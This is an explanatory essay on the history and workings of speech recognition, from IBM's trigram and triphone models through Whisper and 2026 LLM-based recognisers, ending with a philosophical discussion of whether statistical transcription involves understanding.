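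The sound of a phone also depends on the phones around it. Neufeld, reviewing Jelinek's textbook *Statistical Methods for Speech Recognition*, notes that the "i" in "king" has a waveform closer to the "o" in "moves" than to the "i" in "bishop", because of the nasal sound that follows it in "king". IBM therefore used triphones, which are separate models of each phone for each pair of neighbouring phones. The "b" in "table", for example, is modelled as a "b" between an "ay" and an "l". Fifty phones give 50³ = 125,000 possible triphones, too many to train, so IBM's researchers grouped the contexts that had similar effects. The program thus gets detailed knowledge of how English sounds from recordings rather than from a phonetician's rules.

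### Scoring the words

The language model has to give a probability to any string of words, including strings that nobody has ever written. Jelinek's group thought at first that these probabilities should come from English grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, said he would write a small grammar, but he never did. The group used trigrams instead, at the suggestion of John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM.

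A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. To estimate how likely "speech" is after "how to recognize", the program ignores "how" and calculates what fraction of the occurrences of "to recognize" in a large body of text are followed by "speech". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these fractions.

Simple counting fails when a sentence contains three words that never occur together in the training text. The count is zero, the product is zero, and the recogniser cannot output the sentence however clearly someone says it. More text helps, but Neufeld points out that no training set can contain every sequence that may turn up. So IBM smoothed the estimates by mixing in shorter contexts:

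P(word | two words before) = λ₃ × trigram fraction + λ₂ × bigram fraction + λ₁ × word frequency

The bigram fraction uses only one word of context, and the word frequency uses none. The three weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. The group knew how to choose the best values from data.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that neither "sail" nor "sale" ever follows "down the" in the training text. Suppose also that "sail" makes up 0.0002 of the words after "the" and 0.00005 of all words, and "sale" 0.002 and 0.0004.

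- sail: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.00005 = 0.000065
- sale: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0004 = 0.00064

Both words are now possible after "down the", and "sale" is about ten times as likely as the other. This kind of model has no entry for what either word means.

### Finding the best string

With 5,000 words to choose from, there are about 10³⁷ possible ten-word strings, so no computer can score them all. The usual solution is dynamic programming. Suppose two partial transcripts have reached the same state at the same frame, and both end in "took down". Whatever comes next will add the same amount to both scores, because neither model uses any earlier context. The lower-scoring transcript can therefore never overtake the other, so the program can safely drop it.

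IBM used a version of this method, the Viterbi algorithm, which follows only the best path through the hidden states. In the example with "s" and "p", it would keep 0.0672 and ignore the other 0.0336, so it can occasionally pick the wrong string. Jelinek's group knowingly accepted this. Programs also save time by dropping strings that score far below the best one, as Harpy's beam search did.

### From senseless sentences to office letters

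IBM's researchers began with sentences they had generated themselves. Their New Raleigh grammar was a network with a list of words at each step, from which the program picked one at random with equal probability. It produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Native speakers read them aloud in a soundproofed room. Jelinek observes that all these sentences are structurally English, although most make no sense.

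These sentences are not about anything, so knowing the topic of a conversation could not have helped anyone transcribe them. They suited the group because the researchers had written the grammar, so they knew the exact probability of every sentence and had only the acoustic probabilities left to estimate.

The same work produced perplexity, a measure of how hard a recognition task is. It expresses the remaining uncertainty about the next word as a number of equally likely choices. It is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. For a piece of text, it is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

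Jelinek calls the ARPA project's branching factor a "false measure" because it ignores how likely each permitted word is. If a grammar permits 100 words at some point but people nearly always say the same one, the branching factor there is 100 and the perplexity is close to 1. The New Raleigh grammar had a perplexity of about 7, which is low for real English.

In about 1978 the group switched from artificial grammars to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence. Its new system, Tangora, had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and took its name from Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. Users read the sentences aloud with a pause after each word, into a microphone close to the mouth, and the system needed training on each person's voice. With those restrictions it ran at close to the speed of speech by 1984, as the group had promised its managers.

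The researchers kept trying to improve on trigrams, and Jelinek says they were "sure" that a suitable use of grammar would do better. They added the parts of speech of the preceding words and got no improvement. Models built from decision trees helped, but too little to justify the extra complication. The researchers also paid for a collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand, so that a program could learn grammar from examples. Nobody there thought the trigram was a good account of English, but it lasted because the alternatives they tried did not beat it by enough.

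### How much the language model contributes

An experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen gives an idea of how much of a classical recogniser's accuracy came from P(W). Mark Liberman reported it in January 2013 in *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* on Language Log. Lee and Chen used sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal* that contained only the 5,000 most common words. They kept the acoustic model, training recordings and test recordings the same, and changed only the language model.

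| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram (two words of context) | 58 | 5.1% |
| Bigram (one word of context) | 110 | 7.4% |
| Single-word frequencies | 742 | 32.8% |
| None (all words equally likely) | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Without a language model, the system got more than two-thirds of the words wrong. A model that used only word frequencies halved the errors, and one that also used the one previous word removed most of the rest.

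These figures need some caution, because real recognisers weight the language model's probability before combining it with the acoustic model's. Vincent Vanhoucke, commenting on the post, explained that they raise it to a power, typically 12 to 16, which multiplies its logarithm by that amount. The language scores in the beach example can be read as already multiplied. He took this to mean that recognisers rely on the language model that much more than the acoustic model, but Liberman replied that the weight is there partly because the two models' probabilities fall in different ranges. One reason, given by another commenter, Rogier van Dalen, is that hidden Markov models exaggerate the differences between candidates by counting much of the same evidence repeatedly in overlapping frames.

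Lee and Chen had fixed the weight at 15 for every run, which was best for the trigram and bigram models. Lowering it to 14 cut the error rate with single-word frequencies from 32.82% to 31.05%, and they were still testing lower values when Liberman wrote. Recognisers also apply a penalty for each extra word, which needs tuning too. The last row, which treats all words as equally likely, is the least reliable because strings with fewer words have an advantage. According to van Dalen, "for an" will therefore always come out as "foreign". He also suspected that the system chose at random between words that sound the same, such as "do" and "due". Liberman later added that the weight and the word penalty made the experiment less than ideal for comparing machines with people.

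The pattern seems to hold for later systems. In a 2019 forum thread titled *perform decoding without LM*, a user of the speech toolkit Kaldi reported an error rate of 5.29% on clear audiobook recordings with a trigram model, and between 39% and 41% after removing the language model's scores in two different ways. This was one person's informal test, but it used a newer acoustic model and different recordings.

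Lee concluded from the experiment that the field had relied on language models and neglected the acoustic side, where people are much better. Liberman cites a 1978 test in which people had an error rate of 2.3% on words spoken one at a time from a list of more than 26,000. Extending the trend in Lee and Chen's table to a vocabulary of that size predicts an error rate of 90.5% for the machine. Liberman warns that this projection is not reliable, partly because isolated words are easier to recognise than words in a sentence. Still, it suggests that these recognisers probably depended on expectations more than listeners do, whereas Pierce thought that machines would fail because they lacked a listener's expectations.

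Even classical recognisers did more than match acoustic features. Lee and Chen's also used a model of word strings, without which it would have been useless for dictation.

### A clue too far back

A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. The draft textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) opens with a sentence that a trigram model of Jane Austen's novels generated at random. It includes the words "now and then I bowed and they perceived a chaise and four". Any three neighbouring words sound like Austen, but the sentence as a whole does not make sense.

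In transcription, the same weakness causes errors when the evidence for a word is several words away. In "The jib was ripped, so we took down the sail," the last word sounds identical to "sale," so the acoustic model gives both the same score and the choice depends on the language model. A trigram model uses only "down the" to predict the word. With the invented counts given earlier, "sale" would be ten times as likely as "sail," and the transcript would be wrong.

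A model with three words of context would include "took", which might help a little, since people take down sails more often than sales. But the strongest clue is "jib", a kind of sail, which comes eight words before the end. A model based on counting can't practically use that much context, because almost every run of nine words is new. A language model trained on sailing magazines would probably get the sentence right, but it would also tend to write "sail" when someone talked about a sale.

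Ronnie Rosenfeld, a summer intern at IBM, tried to get round this with a "trigger" language model, in which the topic could influence the prediction of later words. In principle, a word like "jib" could raise the probability of "sail" anywhere later in the text. The model still relies on statistics about which words occur together, but it goes some way towards Pierce's "general sense" of a conversation.

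### One network for sound and language

Neural networks were first used in recognisers to replace one part of the system. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training tunes until the outputs match examples. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes hybrid systems in which a network predicted the state of a hidden Markov model from each frame. The rest of the recogniser, including the separate language model, stayed the same.

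From about 2015 the field moved to networks that perform the whole task. The overview *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) explains that engineers used to tune the acoustic model, the language model and the pronunciation dictionary separately, but train the newer systems with a single objective.

The first is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. The network labels every frame with a piece of text or a "blank", and the program then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks, so that "s s blank p p" becomes "sp". The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all the labellings that reduce to it, much as a hidden Markov model sums over paths. The second design, the transducer, adds a network that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far and so acts as a language model. The third is the attention-based encoder-decoder,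 in which an encoder network processes the whole recording and a decoder network writes the transcript, drawing on any part of the encoder's output.

The encoder-decoder no longer uses Bayes' theorem. It estimates P(W|A) directly, one word at a time:

P(W|A) = P(w₁|A) × P(w₂|w₁, A) × P(w₃|w₁, w₂, A) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next word (in practice, usually a fragment of a word) given all the sound and all the words so far. Trigrams cut the history down to two words to make counting possible, but a network doesn't count, so it can condition on the full history. More importantly for the dispute about understanding, each step combines the evidence from the sound and from the earlier words into one probability. In the beach example, we could see that the sound favoured one phrase and the language model the other, but an encoder-decoder has no such pair of scores to inspect.

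Battenberg, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, compared the three designs at the Chinese company Baidu. On a widely used benchmark, transducers and encoder-decoders without a separate language model did better than the best reported CTC systems with one. Removing the language model from Lee and Chen's recogniser had made it far less accurate, but the newer networks had learned enough about word strings from transcripts to do without a separate one.

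### Whisper

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a well-documented example of the encoder-decoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) how they trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. They tried to filter out transcripts that other recognisers had made, so that Whisper would not learn to imitate their output.

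Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time. A program converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy there is in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder starts with two sets of filters that slide along the chart. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that each filter covers about 40 milliseconds, which is long enough to capture the burst of a consonant or the glide into a vowel. The second set moves two columns at a time, which halves the number of columns to 1,500. Further layers let every moment of the recording affect the representation of every other.

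The decoder writes the transcript in word fragments. It begins with markers for the language and the task (transcription or translation into English). At each step it combines the text so far with the encoder's output and gives a probability to every fragment in its vocabulary. For long recordings, Whisper uses a beam search that keeps the five best partial transcripts. When the decoder reaches the last word of the sailing sentence, its input includes "jib" and "ripped", so the clue is available. Experiments can test whether networks like this use such clues.

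Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". They trained it with the transcript of the preceding audio as additional input, hoping that it would learn to use longer context to resolve ambiguous sound. Across seven sets of long recordings, including earlier text lowered the average error rate only slightly, from 10.2% to 10.0%. Errors fell on five of the sets but rose from 4.61% to 6.16% on clips from a comedy show full of unusual words.

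Errors in early versions of Whisper show how strong the decoder's expectations are. These versions often inserted a name for the speaker that was plausible but almost always wrong. Many transcripts on the internet include speakers' names, so the network had learned to predict one, though the sound rarely indicated which. Radford and colleagues removed the behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names.

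It is harder to say how much of Whisper's accuracy comes from these expectations. Radford and colleagues compared it with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier neural recogniser, used without a language model. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on clear audiobooks, but across 13 other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 29.3%. Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper's advantage is partly due to its decoder. But Whisper was also trained on far more varied data, and they say it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the encoder and how much from the decoder.

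### The language model inside the network

Since 2022, researchers have examined more directly what recognisers learn about language when engineers don't supply a separate language model. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, write that sound and language components are "no longer cleanly separated" in modern systems. The decoder learns an internal language model from its training transcripts. The encoder of a CTC system also does this to some extent, although the 2014 paper on attention said that CTC could be seen as an acoustic-only model.

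One of their experiments is a modern counterpart to Lee and Chen's. They trained CTC recognisers on audiobooks and limited how much sound the network could use at once, then tested each with and without an external language model. When the network could use the whole recording, the error rate was 5.00% without the language model and 3.88% with it. When it could use only 0.3 seconds at a time, about the length of a short word, the rates were 40.83% and 18.05%.

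The narrow-window recogniser is a little like a classical acoustic model and depends on outside help in a similar way. The wide-window recogniser needs much less help. This must be partly because it has more acoustic evidence, since the sounds on either side of a word affect its pronunciation. But Zeineldeen and colleagues suggest that a narrow window may also weaken the internal language model, because a network that never gets more than a word at a time has little chance to learn which words go together. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

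The internal language model is a nuisance to an engineer who wants to use a different one, for instance to adapt a recogniser to medical dictation. Adding the new model's score to the network's would count expectations about words twice. Bayes' theorem gives the remedy. It implies that P(A|W) is proportional to P(W|A) ÷ P(W), so the engineer estimates the internal language model and subtracts its log score before adding the new one. Zeineldeen and colleagues found that an encoder-decoder benefited more from good external models after this subtraction. They also found that external models with a perplexity above about 100 hardly helped. The internal model's own perplexity was 110, so a weaker external model had little to add. (They measured perplexity over word fragments, so these figures are not comparable with Lee and Chen's.)

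### Recognisers in 2026

Many current systems replace the decoder with a large language model, a network already trained on a vast amount of text before it receives any audio. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one from the Chinese company Tencent. An audio encoder turns speech into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converts these into the form in which the language model receives text, and the language model writes the transcript. The training data came to tens of millions of hours of speech, too much to transcribe by hand, so the team had several existing recognisers transcribe it, combined their outputs by a kind of vote and discarded unreliable results. On the clear audiobook test, the system and one competitor each got about 1.2% of words wrong.

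Users can also give Hy ASR 3.0 written context ahead of the audio, such as a list of expected terms, a summary or the preceding conversation. In a system like this, a one-sentence summary might have the same effect as the different training text that the coastal language model needed in the beach example.

Yin and colleagues also tested words that sound the same as or very similar to other words, where a clue elsewhere in the utterance shows which is meant. In one example, a speaker says that something is a white deer and not an egret. The Mandarin words sound alike, but the system writes each in the right place. It recognised 61.88% of the target words in this test, compared with 54.64% for the best system from another company. Yin and colleagues point out that they compared different systems rather than one system with and without the clues. The scores therefore don't show how much the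 context contributed.

*LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) goes further, describing a design with no separate audio encoder, in which the language model works directly from the spectrogram. But a single network is not always the most accurate choice. In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same large language models. In one, the language model received the encoder's output directly and wrote the transcript. In the other, a CTC recogniser and a language model each scored the candidate transcripts, and the program added the two log scores, a method closely related to the noisy-channel rule.

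On recordings like those used in training, adding separate scores generally worked better. With the largest language model, this method had an error rate of 5.73%, against 6.13% for the integrated system, or 6.05% when the integrated system also used CTC scores. On a more varied public leaderboard, the integrated system had the lower average error rate, mostly because it did better on kinds of recording unlike its training data. Both systems used a language model trained on far more text than IBM ever counted, but they differed in whether the language model received the sound or only scored the words.

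## Does recognising words by statistics sidestep understanding?

Geoffrey Pullum, the linguist who called speech recognition "noise-burst classification", published several short essays in May 2013 about how far computers still were from processing language. ArnoldIT's *What is Happening with Natural Language Processing* (2013) quotes his view that, to process language, a program would need enough syntax to identify a sentence, enough semantics to extract its literal meaning, and enough pragmatics to infer what the speaker intended. In "Speech Recognition vs. Language Processing", Pullum argued that recognisers do none of this. Durusau's excerpt from the essay includes a comparison with the cattle drivers' song "Rawhide", in which the driver should rope and brand the animals without trying to understand them.

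His example was the bank's telephone line, which only has to tell "pay a bill" from "transfer funds". The system makes no use of the fact that each phrase is a verb and its object. Pullum wrote that all that matters about "pay" is that it "doesn't sound like *tran-*". Designers work hard to make the choices this easy. Mark Liberman explained in reply to a comment on Language Log that they try to leave as little uncertainty as possible about what the caller will say next.

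Pullum worried more that such shortcuts would remove the incentive to build anything better. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his complaint that if you asked Google which British newspapers were *not* part of the Murdoch empire, it returned pages about the ones that were. Because people managed with search engines, phone menus and rough statistical translation, he expected real language processing to arrive perhaps a decade late. Chatbots that could answer the newspaper question appeared about a decade later, but they were not built on the explicit grammatical analysis he had been waiting for.

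In October 2016 Microsoft announced a recogniser that made about as many errors as people did on recorded telephone conversations. Pullum then admitted, in a Language Log comment quoted in Lumley's *Brute force and ignorance* (2016), that he had never expected to see this happen. In the 1980s he had thought it far harder for a machine to transcribe conversation than to analyse the structure of a correctly written sentence and work out its literal meaning. He had also thought that no machine would ever transcribe conversation without relying on that kind of analysis. Thompson (1989) likewise wrote that unrestricted speech recognition "crucially involves understanding", and that it was out of reach for the time being because no program could judge in general whether something made sense.

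In 2013 Pullum had described recognisers as unable to identify arbitrary sentences reliably, so a lack of understanding seemed to go with a lack of skill. By 2016 recognisers had that skill, as Pullum admitted, and anyone who still denied that they understood had to explain how they managed without understanding. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, gave the explanation that many people now give. He said that Microsoft's system worked by "computing and statistics, not linguistics", because it estimated which words tend to follow one, two or three others, and which sounds follow which, but had no information about nouns or verbs.

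Some details in Lumley's description are too simple. *Achieving human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) reports that the system's language modelling used LSTMs, neural networks that can carry information forward from words much earlier than the last three. The system also relied on some knowledge that people had written down. Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said in Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* that it used a pronouncing dictionary, because there was no point in relearning everything. These corrections don't refute Lumley, since a dictionary of pronunciations contains no meanings, but the difference between counting triples and training a network is important.

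### The argument in steps

Neither Pullum nor Lumley sets the argument out formally, but it seems to be this:

1. A recogniser picks words by scoring how well they fit the sound and how probable they are in that order.
2. Nothing in the recogniser represents what the words are about.
3. Understanding words requires representing what they are about.
4. So the recogniser transcribes words without understanding them.

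The conclusion follows from the second and third premises. The first, "it only computes scores", is there as a reason to believe the second, "nothing in it represents what the words are about", and people often pass from one to the other without noticing the step. But the first describes only how the recogniser chooses, and a score could depend on what the words are about. Hearsay-I, for example, scored proposed chess moves partly by the position on the board.

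The second premise is also easy to confuse with the claim that IBM's designers left meaning out. They did leave it out, but the argument works only if the system contains no meaning at all, including any the designers didn't put there.

### The bank menu is an easy case

The most detailed reply to Pullum came from a linguist's blog, The Lousy Linguist, in posts that include *Blame the linguists!* (2013). The blogger argued that a phone menu is a limited special case of speech recognition, and that dictation programs such as Dragon were already turning open-ended speech into text. Pullum partly conceded this in the same series of essays, writing that classifying noise bursts in a dialogue is "way easier than recognizing continuous text".

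Liberman put the error rate of recognisers at the time at about 30% when they had to identify individual speech sounds. He calculated that, if the errors are independent, the chance of getting every sound right in a five-sound word is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A phone menu can still work at that rate, because a few correctly identified sounds are enough to separate "pay a bill" from "transfer funds". A dictation program also needs expectations about words, because so many words differ by only one or two sounds.

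This objection challenges the first premise in the form the bank menu suggests, in which the machine uses sound alone. It doesn't weaken the overall argument much, because Pullum's side can accept, as Lumley did, that recognisers also score the order of words, and keep the rest of the argument. But it does show that the bank menu is poor evidence for the second premise. A system that only has to tell two phrases apart obviously doesn't need to represent what they are about, whereas this isn't obvious for a system that must transcribe any speech.

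The blogger's other point is that people classify noises too. To tell "b" from "p", a listener relies largely on the short delay between the opening of the lips and the start of the voice. The Lousy Linguist calls this kind of classification the first step in human comprehension. If so, finding the same step in a machine doesn't tell us whether any later steps happen there.

In most products of 2013, a separate program handled those later steps, if anything did. The blogger points out that anyone could feed a transcript into free software that labelled parts of speech, found the subject of each verb and picked out names. He or she therefore disputes Pullum's estimate that the amount of speech being processed and understood was "essentially zero". But any understanding would then be in the program that received the transcript, and Pullum's description of the recogniser would still hold. Some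 people in the speech industry agreed with Pullum. A columnist for the trade publication Speech Technology wrote in *Whats Natural about Natural Language Processing* that neither speech recognition nor speech synthesis has anything to do with natural language "per se".

Videos in which two copies of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, talk to each other show that it can recognise words without being able to respond sensibly to them. In an exchange that Liberman reproduces in Language Log's *That howling void of thoughtlessness beneath*, one says "It's OK. Really." and the other, having recognised every word, replies that it doesn't understand "it's okay really". Recognition was not perfect ("as yet imperfect" became "at Yegan perfect"), but it worked much better than the conversation. Liberman warns against concluding that conversation is the harder problem, because the joke tests Siri's conversation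 far more than its speech recognition. Both copies were also built to answer requests, not make them.

### What word statistics borrow from writers

A deeper reply is to challenge the second premise. A language model's probabilities come from text written by people who mostly understood what they were writing. Suppose a recording leaves it unclear whether a ship "sank" or "sang". In almost any collection of English, "ship" will be followed by "sank" more often than by "sang", because people know that ships sink and write about it. The recogniser then gets the word right because of a fact about ships that nobody programmed into it.

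Statistical models can pick up information about grammar without having any built in. Lumley's remark that the machine knew nothing of "how colorless green ideas sleep" alludes to Noam Chomsky, who in 1957 used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue that whether a sentence is grammatical has nothing to do with how probable it is. Nobody had ever said that sentence or the same words in reverse, yet only the first is grammatical. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text and found that it made the grammatical version about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. The model predicted each word from the previous one using a few word classes it had learned from the text, without being given categories such as adjective or verb. Statistical models could pick up information about meaning too.

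Pullum's side can answer that the meaning comes only from the people who wrote the training text. They understood ships, and their understanding shaped the model's table of numbers. Similarly, people who know where a bridge is may wear a path to it across a field, but nobody would say that the path knows where the bridge is. If we replaced every word in the training text with an arbitrary code, always using the same code for the same word, the model would have exactly the same numbers.

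The information is second-hand, but so is much of what people know, so that doesn't seem to me to be the real problem. Most people who know that a jib is a sail learned it from someone else's words and have never touched one. They differ from the path in what they can do with what they have picked up. Someone who reads that a ship sank can work out that it is now under water, that a frigate could sink in the same way, and that the passengers were probably in danger.

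By this test a trigram model has very little. It may have a count for "the ship sank" and none for "the frigate sank", and even with smoothing, its counts for "ship" don't help it estimate the probability of that second phrase. It also cannot use any clue more than two words back. So although its numbers depend on what words are about, it is fair to say that nothing in it represents a ship. Borrowed traces of meaning are not enough to overturn the second premise for the recognisers that IBM built.

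The judgement is harder for a neural language model. It turns each word into a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to words used in similar contexts. What it learns about ships can therefore carry over to frigates, even in new sentences. This is at least the beginning of what the trigram model lacks. It doesn't show that the network represents ships in any full sense, which depends partly on what we take understanding to be. But it does mean that learning from statistics isn't enough to establish the second premise for a network. Microsoft's 2016 system already included networks of this kind, so Lumley's confident verdict went further than his description of the method could support.

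### Whether linguists had anything better

The third reply is that the engineers had nothing else to use. In *Pullum's NLP Lament* (2013), the blogger The Lousy Linguist predicts that four leading linguists from different schools would give vastly different analyses of Pullum's question about the Murdoch newspapers. The blogger also doubts that a program built from the comprehensive grammar of English that Pullum co-wrote with Rodney Huddleston would make fewer glaring errors than Google's translations did. On this view, blaming engineers for not using proper linguistics is like blaming drug companies for not curing Alzheimer's disease with proper neuroscience.

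This is a reasonable defence of the engineers, but it doesn't count against any of the four steps. A machine may fail to understand even if nobody could have built one that did. The reply does bear on the third premise if we take "representing what words are about" to mean carrying out the kind of analysis that linguists describe. Linguists don't agree on what that analysis is, so they can't show that people carry it out, and it would be unfair to demand it of machines. But Pullum doesn't need such a strict reading of the premise. We know that people understand the newspaper question because they can answer it, whether or not anyone can explain how.

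Systems built on linguistic knowledge were an alternative to statistical ones in the 1970s, but they performed worse. Patti Price of the research institute SRI International, writing in the 1990s, gave a reason that has little to do with the value of that knowledge. *Combining Linguistic with Statistical Methods in Automatic Speech Understanding* describes these systems as dividing the work among modules for sounds, words, grammar, meaning and so on, each of which had to settle on an answer before the next one began. If seven modules in a row are each 90% accurate, the whole is right less than half the time (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). Statistical models kept many possibilities open until all the evidence was available, and they needed much less research to do better. Price's description doesn't fit every system of the period, since Hearsay-II's programs consulted one another, but Hearsay-II's designers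 also blamed some of its errors on decisions made too early.

If Price is right, the success of statistics showed that delaying decisions helps. It was much weaker evidence about whether grammar and meaning could help, since a system could have delayed its decisions and used both. IBM's attempts to add grammar to its trigrams are better evidence that the gain from grammar would have been small at the time, though there were only a few attempts. Price also notes that statistical recognisers never gave up linguistics entirely. People still chose which speech sounds to model, wrote the dictionaries and supplied rules for how pronunciation varies. The engineers sidestepped the part of linguistics that deals with sentences and their meaning.

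By the 1990s the two camps hardly spoke. Price imagines each dismissing the other's work in identical words, as "uninteresting collections of ad hoc ungeneralizable methods for limited domains". Liberman has defended speech recognition against unfair attacks for years, but in the Language Log post *The right boot of the warner of the baron* he argues that existing solutions in language technology as a whole need too much data and have too little practical understanding and common sense.

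### People who recognise words they do not understand

People can recognise words without understanding them, so Pierce was not right about all human listening. If he had been, it would be surprising for any machine to transcribe well without understanding.

People can recognise words without understanding the sentence they form. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clear, read speech, and noted that people can also recognise clearly spoken nonsense sentences. Liberman suggested testing people and machines on random phrases such as "unknowable credential amplification". Most people could write that down without being able to say what it might refer to. But they do know each word, so the example doesn't show that people can recognise words without any understanding.

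Language learners may even write down speech without recognising the words. One of Liberman's readers recalled a beginners' Japanese course in which the teacher read out 10 or 20 sentences and the students wrote them down, although some of the vocabulary and sentence structures were completely unfamiliar. The students used both kana, which spell out syllables, and kanji, characters that mostly stand for words or parts of words. Someone who knows the sounds of Japanese can write an unknown word in kana, but choosing the right kanji usually requires knowing which word it is. So where the words were new, the students were probably writing down sounds rather than recognising words. The reader thought the exercise was a good way to learn how the language sounded, but didn't say how accurate the transcriptions were.

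The clearest separation between recognising words and understanding them appears after brain damage. People with transcortical sensory aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, speak fluently and can repeat what others say, sometimes in whole sentences, but understand little of it. In 1968 Norman Geschwind and two colleagues described a woman with severe brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning who showed no sign of understanding speech for years. She echoed what people said to her, finished familiar rhymes such as "Roses are red" when someone began them, and learned the words of new songs. Other patients who echo speech correct grammatical mistakes as they repeat a sentence but leave absurdities unchanged. These people are not merely playing back sounds, so something like a language model seems to have survived their loss of comprehension.

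Repeating a sentence aloud is still not transcribing it, but people with word-meaning deafness can repeat spoken words, and often write them to dictation, without understanding them by ear. Their hearing is normal, and they understand the same words in print. The Edinburgh physician Byrom Bramwell described an early case in 1897. When his patient was asked "Do you like to come to Edinburgh?", she did not understand the question. She repeated it, wrote it down, read what she had written, and then understood. This case is more telling than the Japanese dictation because nobody could spell "Edinburgh" correctly from its sound alone. She must have recognised the word to write it, before she knew what she was being asked.

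These cases show that people can still recognise words when they fail to understand them. That counts against the strongest reading of Pierce, at least for short, clear utterances in a quiet room. It is still unclear whether such patients could make out the words of a conversation on his noisy train. The cases also don't show that someone could learn to recognise words without ever having understood anything. Bramwell's patient had learned her words by using them with other people, and she still knew what they meant, but could no longer understand them when she heard them.

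A correct transcript doesn't by itself prove that a machine understands speech, since Bramwell's patient could produce one without understanding. But cases like hers don't show that recognisers transcribe as she did. Doctors know that such patients don't understand what they hear because the patients fail at other tasks, such as pointing to a named object or following a spoken instruction. A recogniser that only outputs text can't be given such tests, so the evidence has to come from its mistakes and its internal workings.

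## What would count as understanding in a machine?

Everyone, including Bramwell's patient herself, could tell that she had not understood the question about Edinburgh. But people disagree about what would count as understanding in a machine. A mistake or an internal state is evidence of understanding only on some account of what understanding is, and six accounts have shaped the dispute over speech recognition.

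One example can serve for all six. A sailor says to a dictation machine, "The jib was ripped, so we took down the sail." The machine, a trigram recogniser trained on sailing magazines, types every word correctly, including "sail".

### Responding as someone who understood would

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer. In 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The new question, quoted in a reader's comment on Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* (2011), is whether a digital computer with enough storage and speed, and "an appropriate programme", could play its part satisfactorily. The usual conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that we should consider a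 computer intelligent if it can pass for human in online chat.

Turing's paper includes an imagined oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the student answers that it would spoil the metre. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would fit, but the student replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing observed that teachers use such questions to find out whether a pupil understands the material or has learned it "parrot fashion".

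On this account, understanding a remark means responding to it as someone who understood it would, over a wide range of remarks and follow-up questions. The dictation machine fails this test badly because it responds to everything by typing it. If the sailor asks it "What is a jib?", it types "What is a jib?" Typing "sail" correctly is therefore weak evidence that it understands. The ARPA project applied a similar test over a very small range, passing a sentence if it led to the right database query.

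A machine could also give fitting responses without understanding. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined one that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone might type and looks up the right one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses this machine, usually called Blockhead, because some critics regard language models as real-world approximations of it. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) describes a real case, the quiz-playing computer Watson, which IBM advertised in 2010 as understanding natural language "with all its ambiguity and complexity". Watson beat the human champions of *Jeopardy!*, then failed in the medical work that IBM had promised would follow.

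Defenders of Turing's test can reply that nobody could build Blockhead. Its table would need an entry for every possible remark, and even a small vocabulary allows far too many ten-word remarks to list for the first line of a conversation alone. A real machine that copes with open-ended questioning must be doing something more efficient than looking up answers. Watson's failure may show only that a quiz was too narrow a test. This reply seems right, but it makes fitting responses evidence of understanding rather than understanding itself, because Blockhead is disqualified by the way it produces its answers.

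### Working out the sentence

Pullum wanted a program to analyse sentences and what speakers mean by them. For the sailor's remark, that means working out that "we" took down the sail and that the rip was the reason.

The Gradient's *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* sets a stricter standard. It argues that a machine must recover the one meaning the speaker had in mind, and that an approximately or probably right interpretation is not enough. In one of its examples, a question mentions a reporter who worked in some East European country, and the listener has to realise that the speaker means any reporter who worked in any such country, not one particular reporter.

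The dictation machine doesn't attempt any of this. When it chose "sail", nothing in it recorded who took what down.

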